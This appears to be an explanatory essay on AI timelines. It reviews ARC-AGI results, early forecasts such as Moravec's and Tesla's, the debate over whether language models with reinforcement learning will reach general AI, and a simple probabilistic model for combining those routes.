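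### Did scaling solve ARC-AGI?

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued that larger language models would not solve the puzzles by themselves, because such models mostly reuse patterns from their training data. He recommended combining neural networks with a search through possible programs.

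For five years, the scores supported him. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. But in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It had also trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, which are meant for training.

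Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks, and he saw this as support for his view. He said that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more computing power, so the improvement must have come from new ideas. But researchers at OpenAI described o3 as a language model with more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, o1, which would make it an extension of a known method.

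An earlier experiment makes the label even harder to decide. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the puzzle's examples. This solved 50% of the puzzles in a public set. GPT-4o's 5% score was on a different set, but most of the gap must have come from the procedure, since the model was the same. The procedure resembled both Minerva's repeated answers and the program search that Chollet had recommended.

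Chollet's prediction was correct if scaling means larger models and more text, but wrong if it also includes more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. It is fair to judge him by the narrower meaning, because that is what his original claim was about. But the need for new ideas did not cause a long delay, since o3 arrived only six months after he helped launch a prize of more than $1 million for solving the puzzles.

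Later versions of the test were meant to be harder for reasoning models while staying manageable for people.

| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (December 2024, high computation) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. A *harness* is the software that connects the model to the game and controls which earlier information the model can see. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its standard harness and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. Changing only the harness therefore raised the score by 37 points.

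Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the rest came from new methods and how much from more of the known training, because AI companies publish little about how they train their best models. Someone who counts reasoning models as a new paradigm would date the change to 2024 and treat the later gains as refinements. But reasoning models can also be seen as ordinary language models with extra training, in which case one paradigm covers the whole table.

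### Forecasts that came too early

People tend to retell the forecasts that progress overtook, but those that were too optimistic deserve as much attention. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer-vision programs to estimate that a computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations a second to match the human brain. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Readers have often summarised this as a forecast of human-level AI by about 2010.

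The hardware arrived on time. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer reached a quadrillion operations a second in 2008 and cost about $100 million. At that rate, $10 million would buy ten times the speed Moravec thought necessary. By 2017, a graphics card costing about $700 could do around 11 trillion simple operations a second.

Nobody in 2010 knew how to turn this speed into human-level AI. Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run a mind, and he expected suitable programs to follow once machines were fast enough. He had no working method for producing a mind, so his forecast could not give a latest date. He also left out the computation needed for training, which Cotra later tried to include in her biological anchors forecast. Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within 50 years, by 2038.

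Forecasts for self-driving cars were too early even though a method already existed. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 by updating the software in cars it had already sold. Tesla had none at the end of 2020. It began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it.

In October 2020 Waymo, a competitor owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless car service near Phoenix to the public. Its cars used laser sensors, which Musk had dismissed as a fool's errand at the same 2019 event. They worked only in areas that Waymo had mapped in detail, so its goal was smaller than Musk's.

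Driving also requires a kind of reliability that most benchmarks don't measure. A car that covers 99.99% of miles without a serious mistake still makes one every 10,000 miles, less than the average American drives in a year. The US has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. Improving from 50% to 90% on a test cuts a model's errors by a factor of five, but a car that makes one serious mistake every 10,000 miles may need to cut its errors by a factor of thousands.

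Some recent forecasts about AI expected too much too soon. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. It also records a 60% forecast by Aidan McLau that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but none did. The Millennium problems are famous mathematical questions, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its proof concerning one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem. If that proof holds and settles the prize question, an AI system missed McLau's deadline by only nine months.

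### Can we apply this record to general AI?

Benchmarks are unusually favourable goals for AI developers. Software can quickly check answers to MATH, as it can check proofs of the Erdős problems, so a team can try many techniques and keep whatever works. A company that wants an AI system to run a factory or a research programme may have to wait months to find out whether it did well. The fast progress on MATH is therefore good evidence about other goals that are quick and easy to score, but weaker evidence about the rest.

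High scores have also failed to carry over to new tests. Reasoning models that could solve most of the first ARC-AGI puzzles solved only about 3% of the second set, which people could still solve. But models have done well on each new version sooner. It took five years for the first and little more than a year for the second, and a model scored over 60% on the third within six months. Growing general ability could explain this, but so could developers paying more attention to each new version.

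The tournament's forecasts of general AI have not yet been resolved. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives a median date for "advanced AI" of 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts in AI. To qualify, a system would have to pass a two-hour conversation test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. One argument participants gave for late dates was that scaling might stop working, so developers would need new breakthroughs. The MATH forecasts show that needing a breakthrough can cause little delay, but doing well on one benchmark requires much less than passing all these tests.

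The superforecasters' answers also depended heavily on the question. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. The two definitions differ, but Hadshar finds other answers that are hard to reconcile. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, while 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, which is almost the same date.

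Forecasters' errors on benchmarks are a reason to suspect that the superforecasters' date of 2060 for advanced AI is too late, but we can't use those errors to work out by how much. Steinhardt's forecasters expected AI to take nearly four years to score 50% on MATH, and it took less than one. If we shortened the superforecasters' 38-year wait in the same proportion, advanced AI would arrive around 2031. But we have no good reason to apply that ratio to such a different goal, and using the ratio from Musk's robotaxi forecasts, which were too early, would move the date well past 2060.

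## If today's AI methods fall short, how much later does general AI arrive?

Forecasters disagree about whether present methods will lead to general AI, and about how long it would take if they don't. "Present methods" here means large language models trained on text and then with reinforcement learning, and allowed to reason at length before answering, plus routine improvements to each step. Someone can be sure that these methods will fail and still expect general AI within ten years, because a flaw in one method is weak evidence about when people will find a better one.

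### The case that present methods are enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, made this case in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He points to the poor record of people who have argued the opposite. For about ten years, well-known experts have claimed that deep learning can't reason about causes or use common sense, and AI systems have then done both within a few years.

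Kokotajlo also relies on a trend in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take, and estimates the length at which a system fails half the time. In 2025 the best systems managed about an hour, and he put the doubling time at roughly six months. He thought that if the trend continued to tasks that take a month, AI systems might be able to do a large part of AI research.

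Growth has since been faster than Kokotajlo assumed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at about four months. By spring 2026 the best measured system could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. If that length doubles every four months, it would reach a working month (167 hours) in about 14 months and a working year (2,000 hours) in a little over two years. But METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. The figures are also for tasks that a system completes half the time, whereas Kokotajlo had 80% or 90% reliability in mind.

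Today's methods needn't match people in every respect. Kokotajlo points out that the first aeroplanes used energy far less efficiently than birds, but with enough petrol they could carry loads that no bird could. A company might likewise spend $10 billion teaching a model a job that a person learns in a year.

Small refinements can also add up. People competing to train a small language model as fast as possible have cut the time by a factor of 15 with 21 separate changes. These changes affected almost every part of the process, and none was a breakthrough on its own.

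Kokotajlo also gives the best reason to doubt the trend. Companies have been increasing training compute exponentially, and within a few years they will run out of money to continue at this rate. He suspects that a model can handle tasks about as long as those it trained on, and that training on tasks ten times longer takes at least ten times the compute. If so, progress will slow when spending growth does, unless models start to generalise from short tasks to much longer ones. People do this when they take on a ten-year project without having completed several others first. In 2025 Kokotajlo did not think AI systems were doing it yet.

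### What the sceptics expect

Astral Codex Ten names Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus as sceptics who think AI research took a wrong turn with language models. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first general AI may use deep learning, but not a language model. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. LeCun has not changed his mind as language models have improved. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that he calls them "not a viable path".

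Many researchers share this doubt. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics, conducted for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of those who answered, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The panel listed weaknesses in current systems, including poor long-term planning, no continuous learning and no structured memory of past events.

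The 76% may represent fewer people than it seems to, because participants chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% of them answered the questions on embodied AI, which concerns robots and other systems that act in the physical world (AAAI, 2025). If a similar share answered the question about AGI, the 76% would be about 110 people instead of 360. People who choose to answer an AGI question may also have stronger views than those who skip it.

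The more important limitation is that the question was about methods, not dates. Someone who expects a better method in 2030 and someone who expects one in 2100 could both have answered "very unlikely". The panel's chapter on embodied AI shows how separate the two issues can be. It argues that a system can't learn how to act from passively taking in text or video, which is a serious objection to present methods. Yet it finds no intrinsic obstacle so far to human-level performance, and suggests that some or most of the necessary parts may already exist.

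Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, made a more specific forecast in early 2025. He expected reinforcement learning to turn language models into reliable tools for tasks with easily checked results, but expected them to fail at other tasks. He thought the compute needed would rise steeply with task length, because the models would never learn a general way to stay on track. He also rejected the idea that many small improvements would eventually amount to a new method, arguing that people didn't arrive at the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages.

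The evidence since then hasn't settled the matter. AI systems now complete much longer tasks, but METR's tasks and the recent mathematical results mostly have answers that software can check, and Ruthenis expected progress on such problems. He thinks only a few insights are missing, and his rough guess is that people will find them in 5 to 15 years.

A sceptic who expects a wait of many decades needs a reason to think that the missing idea is hard to find. One reason is that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the brain learns, and they still can't build a machine that learns in the same way. If language models stall, their earlier success won't show that this other problem is nearly solved. Kokotajlo said in the interview that he wished somebody would explain why the remaining problems should take decades, given the many recent advances. A sceptic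 could reply that those advances mostly improved language models.

### Why the wait could still be short

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, agrees with the sceptics that language models will never become general AI. But he sees the brain as evidence that a much better learning algorithm exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of around 100 million similar units, and the genome that describes how to build them is small. The same design allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that the underlying algorithm must be fairly simple.

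Byrnes guesses that a computer with a single gaming graphics card could run such an algorithm at human level, and even train it from scratch. Going from the new method's first impressive result to AI far beyond human ability might take at most two years and 30 person-years of work. But he usually estimates that general AI is 5 to 25 years away, so the sudden transition he predicts could come after a long wait.

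Byrnes's hardware estimate is the easiest part of his argument to challenge. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics card. He could answer that the algorithm doesn't need a stored number for every connection, but nobody can check this without the algorithm. Critics also doubt that a small genome implies a simple method, since much of the brain's structure may come from how cells develop and interact.

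Another objection is that if such a valuable algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes replies that the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, remains unproven even though a proof would bring $1 million and lasting fame, and that a simple answer can still be hard to find. Computing power was also a barrier until recently. By one estimate from 2025, a training run with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later, when many small groups could afford to test ideas at that scale. The person who made the estimate thought such considerations could justify a chance of no more than about 25% within ten years, before accounting for the success of language models.

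Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion in Astral Codex Ten without relying on a theory of the brain. He observes that new methods have tended to take over when extra compute stopped improving the old ones. While language models keep improving, he argues, the leading companies won't risk switching. If the models stall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the alternatives they already have. Progress would then continue from where language models stopped, at about the same rate.

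Particle accelerators followed this envelope-curve pattern for decades. But Alexander assumes that a suitable alternative already exists, and the 43-year gap before modern deep learning in his own list shows that this isn't always true. His best reply is that AI now has far more researchers, money and computers than it did then.

The switch might not be smooth either. If Byrnes is right about how little compute the next method will need, progress would jump far above the old rate. If the new method needs different data or chips, progress could fall behind the old rate for years.

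Kokotajlo's numbers also imply a fairly short wait. He gave a 30% to 40% chance that something crucial is missing and that the current paradigm "basically peters out over the next few years". In that case, he expected companies to overcome the obstacles sometime in the next decade, "maybe 2033, maybe 2035, maybe 2030". He put 80% to 90% of his overall probability for AGI within about ten years.

These figures show how likely Kokotajlo thinks a quick recovery is. The midpoints of his ranges give a 15% chance that AGI takes longer than ten years and a 35% chance that the current paradigm peters out. If AGI takes that long only when the paradigm peters out, 43% of those failures (15 ÷ 35) lead to a long wait, and in the other 57% AGI still arrives within the decade. Using the ends of his ranges, the share with a quick recovery could be anywhere from 33% to 75%. Kokotajlo supports this optimism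 by saying that paradigm shifts of the necessary size arguably happen several times a decade. But his examples include language models, the discovery of scaling laws and the training of AI agents, and a sceptic could say that the missing advance is larger than any of these.

### Can AI systems learn on the job?

A new employee gets better at a job over months, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. Whatever the model learns at work has to go into notes or the text it can see at the time, so it may struggle with a company's own customs, history and half-finished plans, which were not in its training data.

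Byrnes gives the example of running a restaurant, which a person can learn on the job. He expects that developers preparing a language model to do it would collect emails and files from many successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. This could be slow and expensive, and for some jobs the data may not exist. Byrnes's opponents reply that AI systems could eventually do this preparation themselves, and that the result might be hard to distinguish from learning on the job.

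The ARC-AGI-3 results from September 2026 give some support to the view that notes could be enough. GPT-6 Astra had to learn the rules of each game as it played, and better memory tools raised its score to nearly 100% without changing its parameters. But a small game is much simpler than a workplace, and it ends long before a person could gain a year's experience. A better test would be to give a model a real job and see whether, without retraining, it does better work in the sixth month than in the first.

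Kokotajlo thinks companies will make progress on continual learning once the lack of it holds them back. He also thinks AI systems may be able to automate most AI research without it, in which case they could help find the missing method. Byrnes expects language models to be only a useful tool for finding it, like a search engine or a software library.

### Can money make up for a lack of data efficiency?

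People learn a new skill from far fewer examples than AI models need. Kokotajlo suggests that a company could spend $10 billion training a model for one job, but this works best for common jobs. If a million people do the job, the training costs $10,000 per worker, much less than a year's pay in a rich country. If 1,000 people do it, the training costs $10 million per worker, which few companies would pay. General AI, by the usual definition, would have to do both kinds of job, as well as new jobs that nobody has examples of.

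Training data could also limit how far developers can scale up. Epoch AI's median estimate is that language models will run out of new human-written text in 2028. By one rough calculation, a model with about as many parameters as the brain has connections would need 2,700 trillion words and word fragments, far more than people have written. People who are blind from birth take in much less information than others and still develop normal intelligence, so the brain must get more out of each piece of experience than a model does. Developers may be able to do something similar by having models produce their own practice material.

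Some evidence from 2026 suggests that data still matters a great deal, even in mathematics. AlphaProof Nexus did best on Erdős problems in areas with many existing formal proofs, as we would expect if AI systems depend on many related examples. But the problems it failed on may have been harder for other reasons, so the result doesn't show that a lack of data caused the failures.

### How much does more reinforcement learning help?

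Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has analysed how much AI models improve when companies use more compute for reinforcement learning. He used OpenAI's published charts of how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on a mathematics competition. Letting the model do 100 times as much computation per answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to only 66%.

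On these charts, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about half as many points as a tenfold increase in computation per answer. Going from 20% to 80% through training alone would therefore take 10,000 (100 × 100) times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for o3, the next model, shows a similar increase, from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range.

Ord compares this with the initial training on text, where each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the last. Two earlier studies suggest that matching one such step by using more computation per answer takes about 1,000 times as much. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as that, so matching the same step would take a million-fold increase.

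At first, companies could greatly increase reinforcement learning without using much more compute in total, because they had used so little of it. If initial training takes 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1% as much, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 units to 1.1. But xAI reported in July 2025 that the two used about the same amount of compute for Grok 4. In that case, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. Ord estimates that another million-fold increase would require replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size, then using as much electricity as the world produces in five years.

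This is a frozen known-method estimate because it assumes that reinforcement learning doesn't become more efficient. If better algorithms made it three times as efficient each year, a million-fold gain would take about 13 years. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for language models overall between 2020 and 2025, the same gain would take about six years. Nobody knows whether reinforcement learning will improve at either rate. The charts' scores also come from competition problems, which may not measure how much a model has learned about planning or working independently.

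AI capabilities kept improving in the year after Ord published his analysis in October 2025. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, rose steeply between March and September 2026. But Ord had not predicted an immediate halt. In a 2026 discussion of his work on AI and compute, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Companies also publish too little for outsiders to tell how much of the recent improvement came from more reinforcement learning, better algorithms or more computation per answer.

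If the improvement came mostly from using more computation per answer, users have to pay for it every time. For example, GPT-6 Astra needed roughly ten times the budget of its first run to go from two solutions to five on the FrontierMath Erdős problems. Hard mathematics is an extreme case, but an AI system that can do a job only at many times the cost of a person would not meet Davidson's definition of AGI.

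### How long from invention to use?

Alexander expects a short lag because the computers now exist. In 2025 xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips at its Colossus data centre. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) puts the capacity of its successor, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. A company that trusted a new method could therefore test it at full scale without first raising money and spending several years building a data centre.

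One critic of short forecasts puts the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, partly because, the critic argues, even a method invented tomorrow would take too long to develop. Byrnes responds with the history of language models. In 2018, one or two papers described the approach behind GPT. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and the resulting models could solve most of the problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Almost anyone in 2018 would have called this extremely unlikely.

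The critic replied that language models still weren't AGI after those seven years, so their history doesn't show that a new idea can become AGI in that time. This is correct, but it doesn't support a chance as low as 0.1%. The history of language models shows that development can be very fast, but it doesn't show how much development AGI needs.

The answer also depends on the starting point. *Attention*, the mechanism that lets a transformer compare words directly, was already helping translation systems three years before the transformer. ChatGPT came about eight years after that earlier use, instead of the five that Alexander counts from the transformer. At first, nobody knew how important attention would become. The next method may likewise spend years in papers that few people read, especially while language models attract most of the money. François Chollet has argued that OpenAI delayed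 AGI by five to ten years by focusing interest on language models and encouraging companies to stop publishing their research.

Existing computers may also be poorly suited to the new method. Many of AI researchers' software tools will work for almost any large computation, but others are tuned for today's neural networks. AI chips are good at doing many similar multiplications at once. If the new method could not use them well, engineers might have to design and manufacture different chips, which takes years. Collecting data or building practice environments could add another delay. A lag of two years is therefore reasonable only if the new method avoids both delays.

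### Combining the estimates

A forecaster can combine these judgments by treating present methods and new ones as separate routes. The following inputs are illustrative.

- Present methods have a 40% chance of being enough. If they are, the wait has a median of five years and a constant hazard rate.
- The wait for a new method follows the duration rule, counting the nine years since the transformer. Developers then need two more years to put it to use.

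If p is the chance that present methods are enough and s is the chance that the new method is, the probability of general AI within t years is

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p × F(t)) × (1 − s × G(t))

where F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/5) for present methods and, after the first two years, G(t) = (t − 2) ÷ (t + 7) for a new one.

For ten years, F is 75%, because the chance of still waiting halves twice. Multiplying by the 40% chance that present methods are enough gives 30%. The new method has eight years to appear, so G is 8 ÷ 17, or 47%. The chance that both routes fail is 0.70 × 0.53, or 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If the new method has only a 50% chance of being enough, the 47% falls to 24% and the 63% falls to 46%.

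| Within | Present methods only | Any method, if the new one is always enough | Any method, if the new one is enough half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 10 years | 30% | 63% | 46% |
| 20 years | 38% | 79% | 58% |
| 30 years | 39% | 85% | 62% |

The known-method estimate never passes 40%, so it has no median. The any-method median is a little under seven years if the new method is always enough, and about 12 years if it is enough half the time. The last column is too low for the later years because it ignores further methods people might try after the first new one fails.

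With the same inputs, the median wait for general AI if present methods fell short would be 11 years, nine to find a new method and two to put it to use. That is six years longer than the median if present methods were enough and nobody found anything better. But there would be a 25% chance of general AI within five years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 83 years, even if the new method were certain to be enough.

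The next table changes one input at a time, again for the ten-year probability.

| Change | New method always enough | New method enough half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 46% |
| 65% chance that present methods are enough | 73% | 61% |
| 10% chance that present methods are enough | 51% | 29% |
| Count from deep learning, 16 years ago | 53% | 42% |
| Count from the multi-layer perceptron, 59 years ago | 38% | 34% |
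| Six years to put a new method to use, instead of two | 52% | 41% |

The 65% is the middle of the range that Kokotajlo's answer implies. Someone who gives today's methods only a 10% chance of succeeding can still reach an even chance of general AI within ten years if they accept the other inputs. To justify a much lower figure, a sceptic has to argue that the missing advance is large or that more than one is needed.

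### When one input affects another

The formula treats the two routes as independent, which they clearly aren't. Even if the separate chances of 30% and 47% are right, the combined chance could be from 47% to 77%. It would be 47% if present methods succeeded only in cases where a new method would have succeeded too, and 77% if the two never succeeded in the same case.

Both routes need chips, electricity, researchers and investors, which pushes the combined chance towards the lower end. Kokotajlo gives some probability to a long "AI winter" in which the whole effort fails and people try again decades later, or never. That would delay both routes.

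If enormous spending on present methods didn't produce general AI, the problem would probably be harder than it looked, and we should expect to wait longer for a solution. For example, a forecaster might count from the transformer if present methods are enough, but from deep learning if they aren't. Assuming a new method always works, this change lowers the ten-year figure from 63% to 55%.

If present methods succeed, people would search less for alternatives, as Alexander suggests. This matters less because general AI may arrive anyway in those cases. Even if nobody finds a new method in any case where present methods are enough, the ten-year figure falls only to 58%.

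AI systems that fall just short of general AI might be unable to replace researchers but still help them find a new method sooner. Researchers would then find new methods faster if today's methods had nearly succeeded than if they had stalled early.

A forecaster can also count the same advance twice. They might get the five-year median by extending the METR trend, which already includes the gains from reasoning models. If reasoning models count as a new method, extending the trend partly assumes that more such methods will arrive. The forecaster should then either lower the separate probability of new methods or use a slower trend for present ones.

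### Stating and updating a forecast

A useful forecast specifies whether its date assumes today's methods unchanged, known methods that keep improving, or any method. It also defines general AI and lists which methods count as known. Without these details, two people can give the same date for incompatible reasons, or appear to disagree when they are estimating different things.

Conditional questions make the reasoning easier to check. A survey could ask participants for three numbers:

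1. The chance that present methods, with routine improvements, are enough for general AI.
2. The chance of general AI by 2036 if they are enough.
3. The chance of general AI by 2036 if they aren't.

Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that today's methods are enough for general AI, an 80% chance that it arrives by a given date if they are, and a 30% chance that it arrives by then if they aren't. Their overall chance of general AI by that date should be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 50%. If they separately give 15%, at least one answer needs to change. The AAAI question covered only whether today's methods are enough, so we can't turn its result into a date.

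Forecasters should also decide in advance which observations would change their minds, and by how much. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40% chance that present methods are enough, then observes something that would be three times as likely in a world where they are enough as in one where they aren't. The odds rise from 2:3 to 2:1, which is a 67% chance. In the example above, the ten-year probability would rise from 63% to 74%. An observation that favored the opposite view by the same factor would lower the 40% to 18% and the ten-year probability to 54%. The ten-year probability changes less than the probability that present methods are enough, because general AI could still arrive by the other route.

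| Observation | Effect on the chance that present methods are enough |
|---|---|
| AI systems keep completing longer tasks after growth in training compute slows | Raises it |
| A model completes tasks much longer than any it trained on | Raises it |
| Models improve on work whose quality people can judge only after months | Raises it |
| Task lengths level off while companies are still increasing compute quickly | Lowers it |
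| Each further gain takes many times more computation per answer | Lowers it |
| Several years pass without better learning on the job, and long projects keep failing | Lowers it |

Kokotajlo said he would watch METR's measurements most closely, but they have reached the limit of the available tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to set up, and someone has to measure how long people take to do them. Until METR or others have enough longer tasks, forecasters can't tell whether the trend has continued, and shouldn't treat the lack of a visible slowdown as evidence that it has.

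He also said an early fall in investment would make him expect longer timelines. Investment hasn't fallen so far. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the year before. A fall would delay both routes, so a forecaster should push back the dates for both as well as lower the chance that present methods are enough.

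A breakthrough in learning on the job would be harder to classify. It would make general AI more likely to arrive soon by some method, but if it counts as a new method, it would also suggest that the old ones were not enough. The same dispute arose over reasoning models, and Kokotajlo replied that he had predicted this new paradigm. Forecasters can avoid this argument by writing down beforehand whether, for example, a language model that updates its own parameters while it works would count as a present method.
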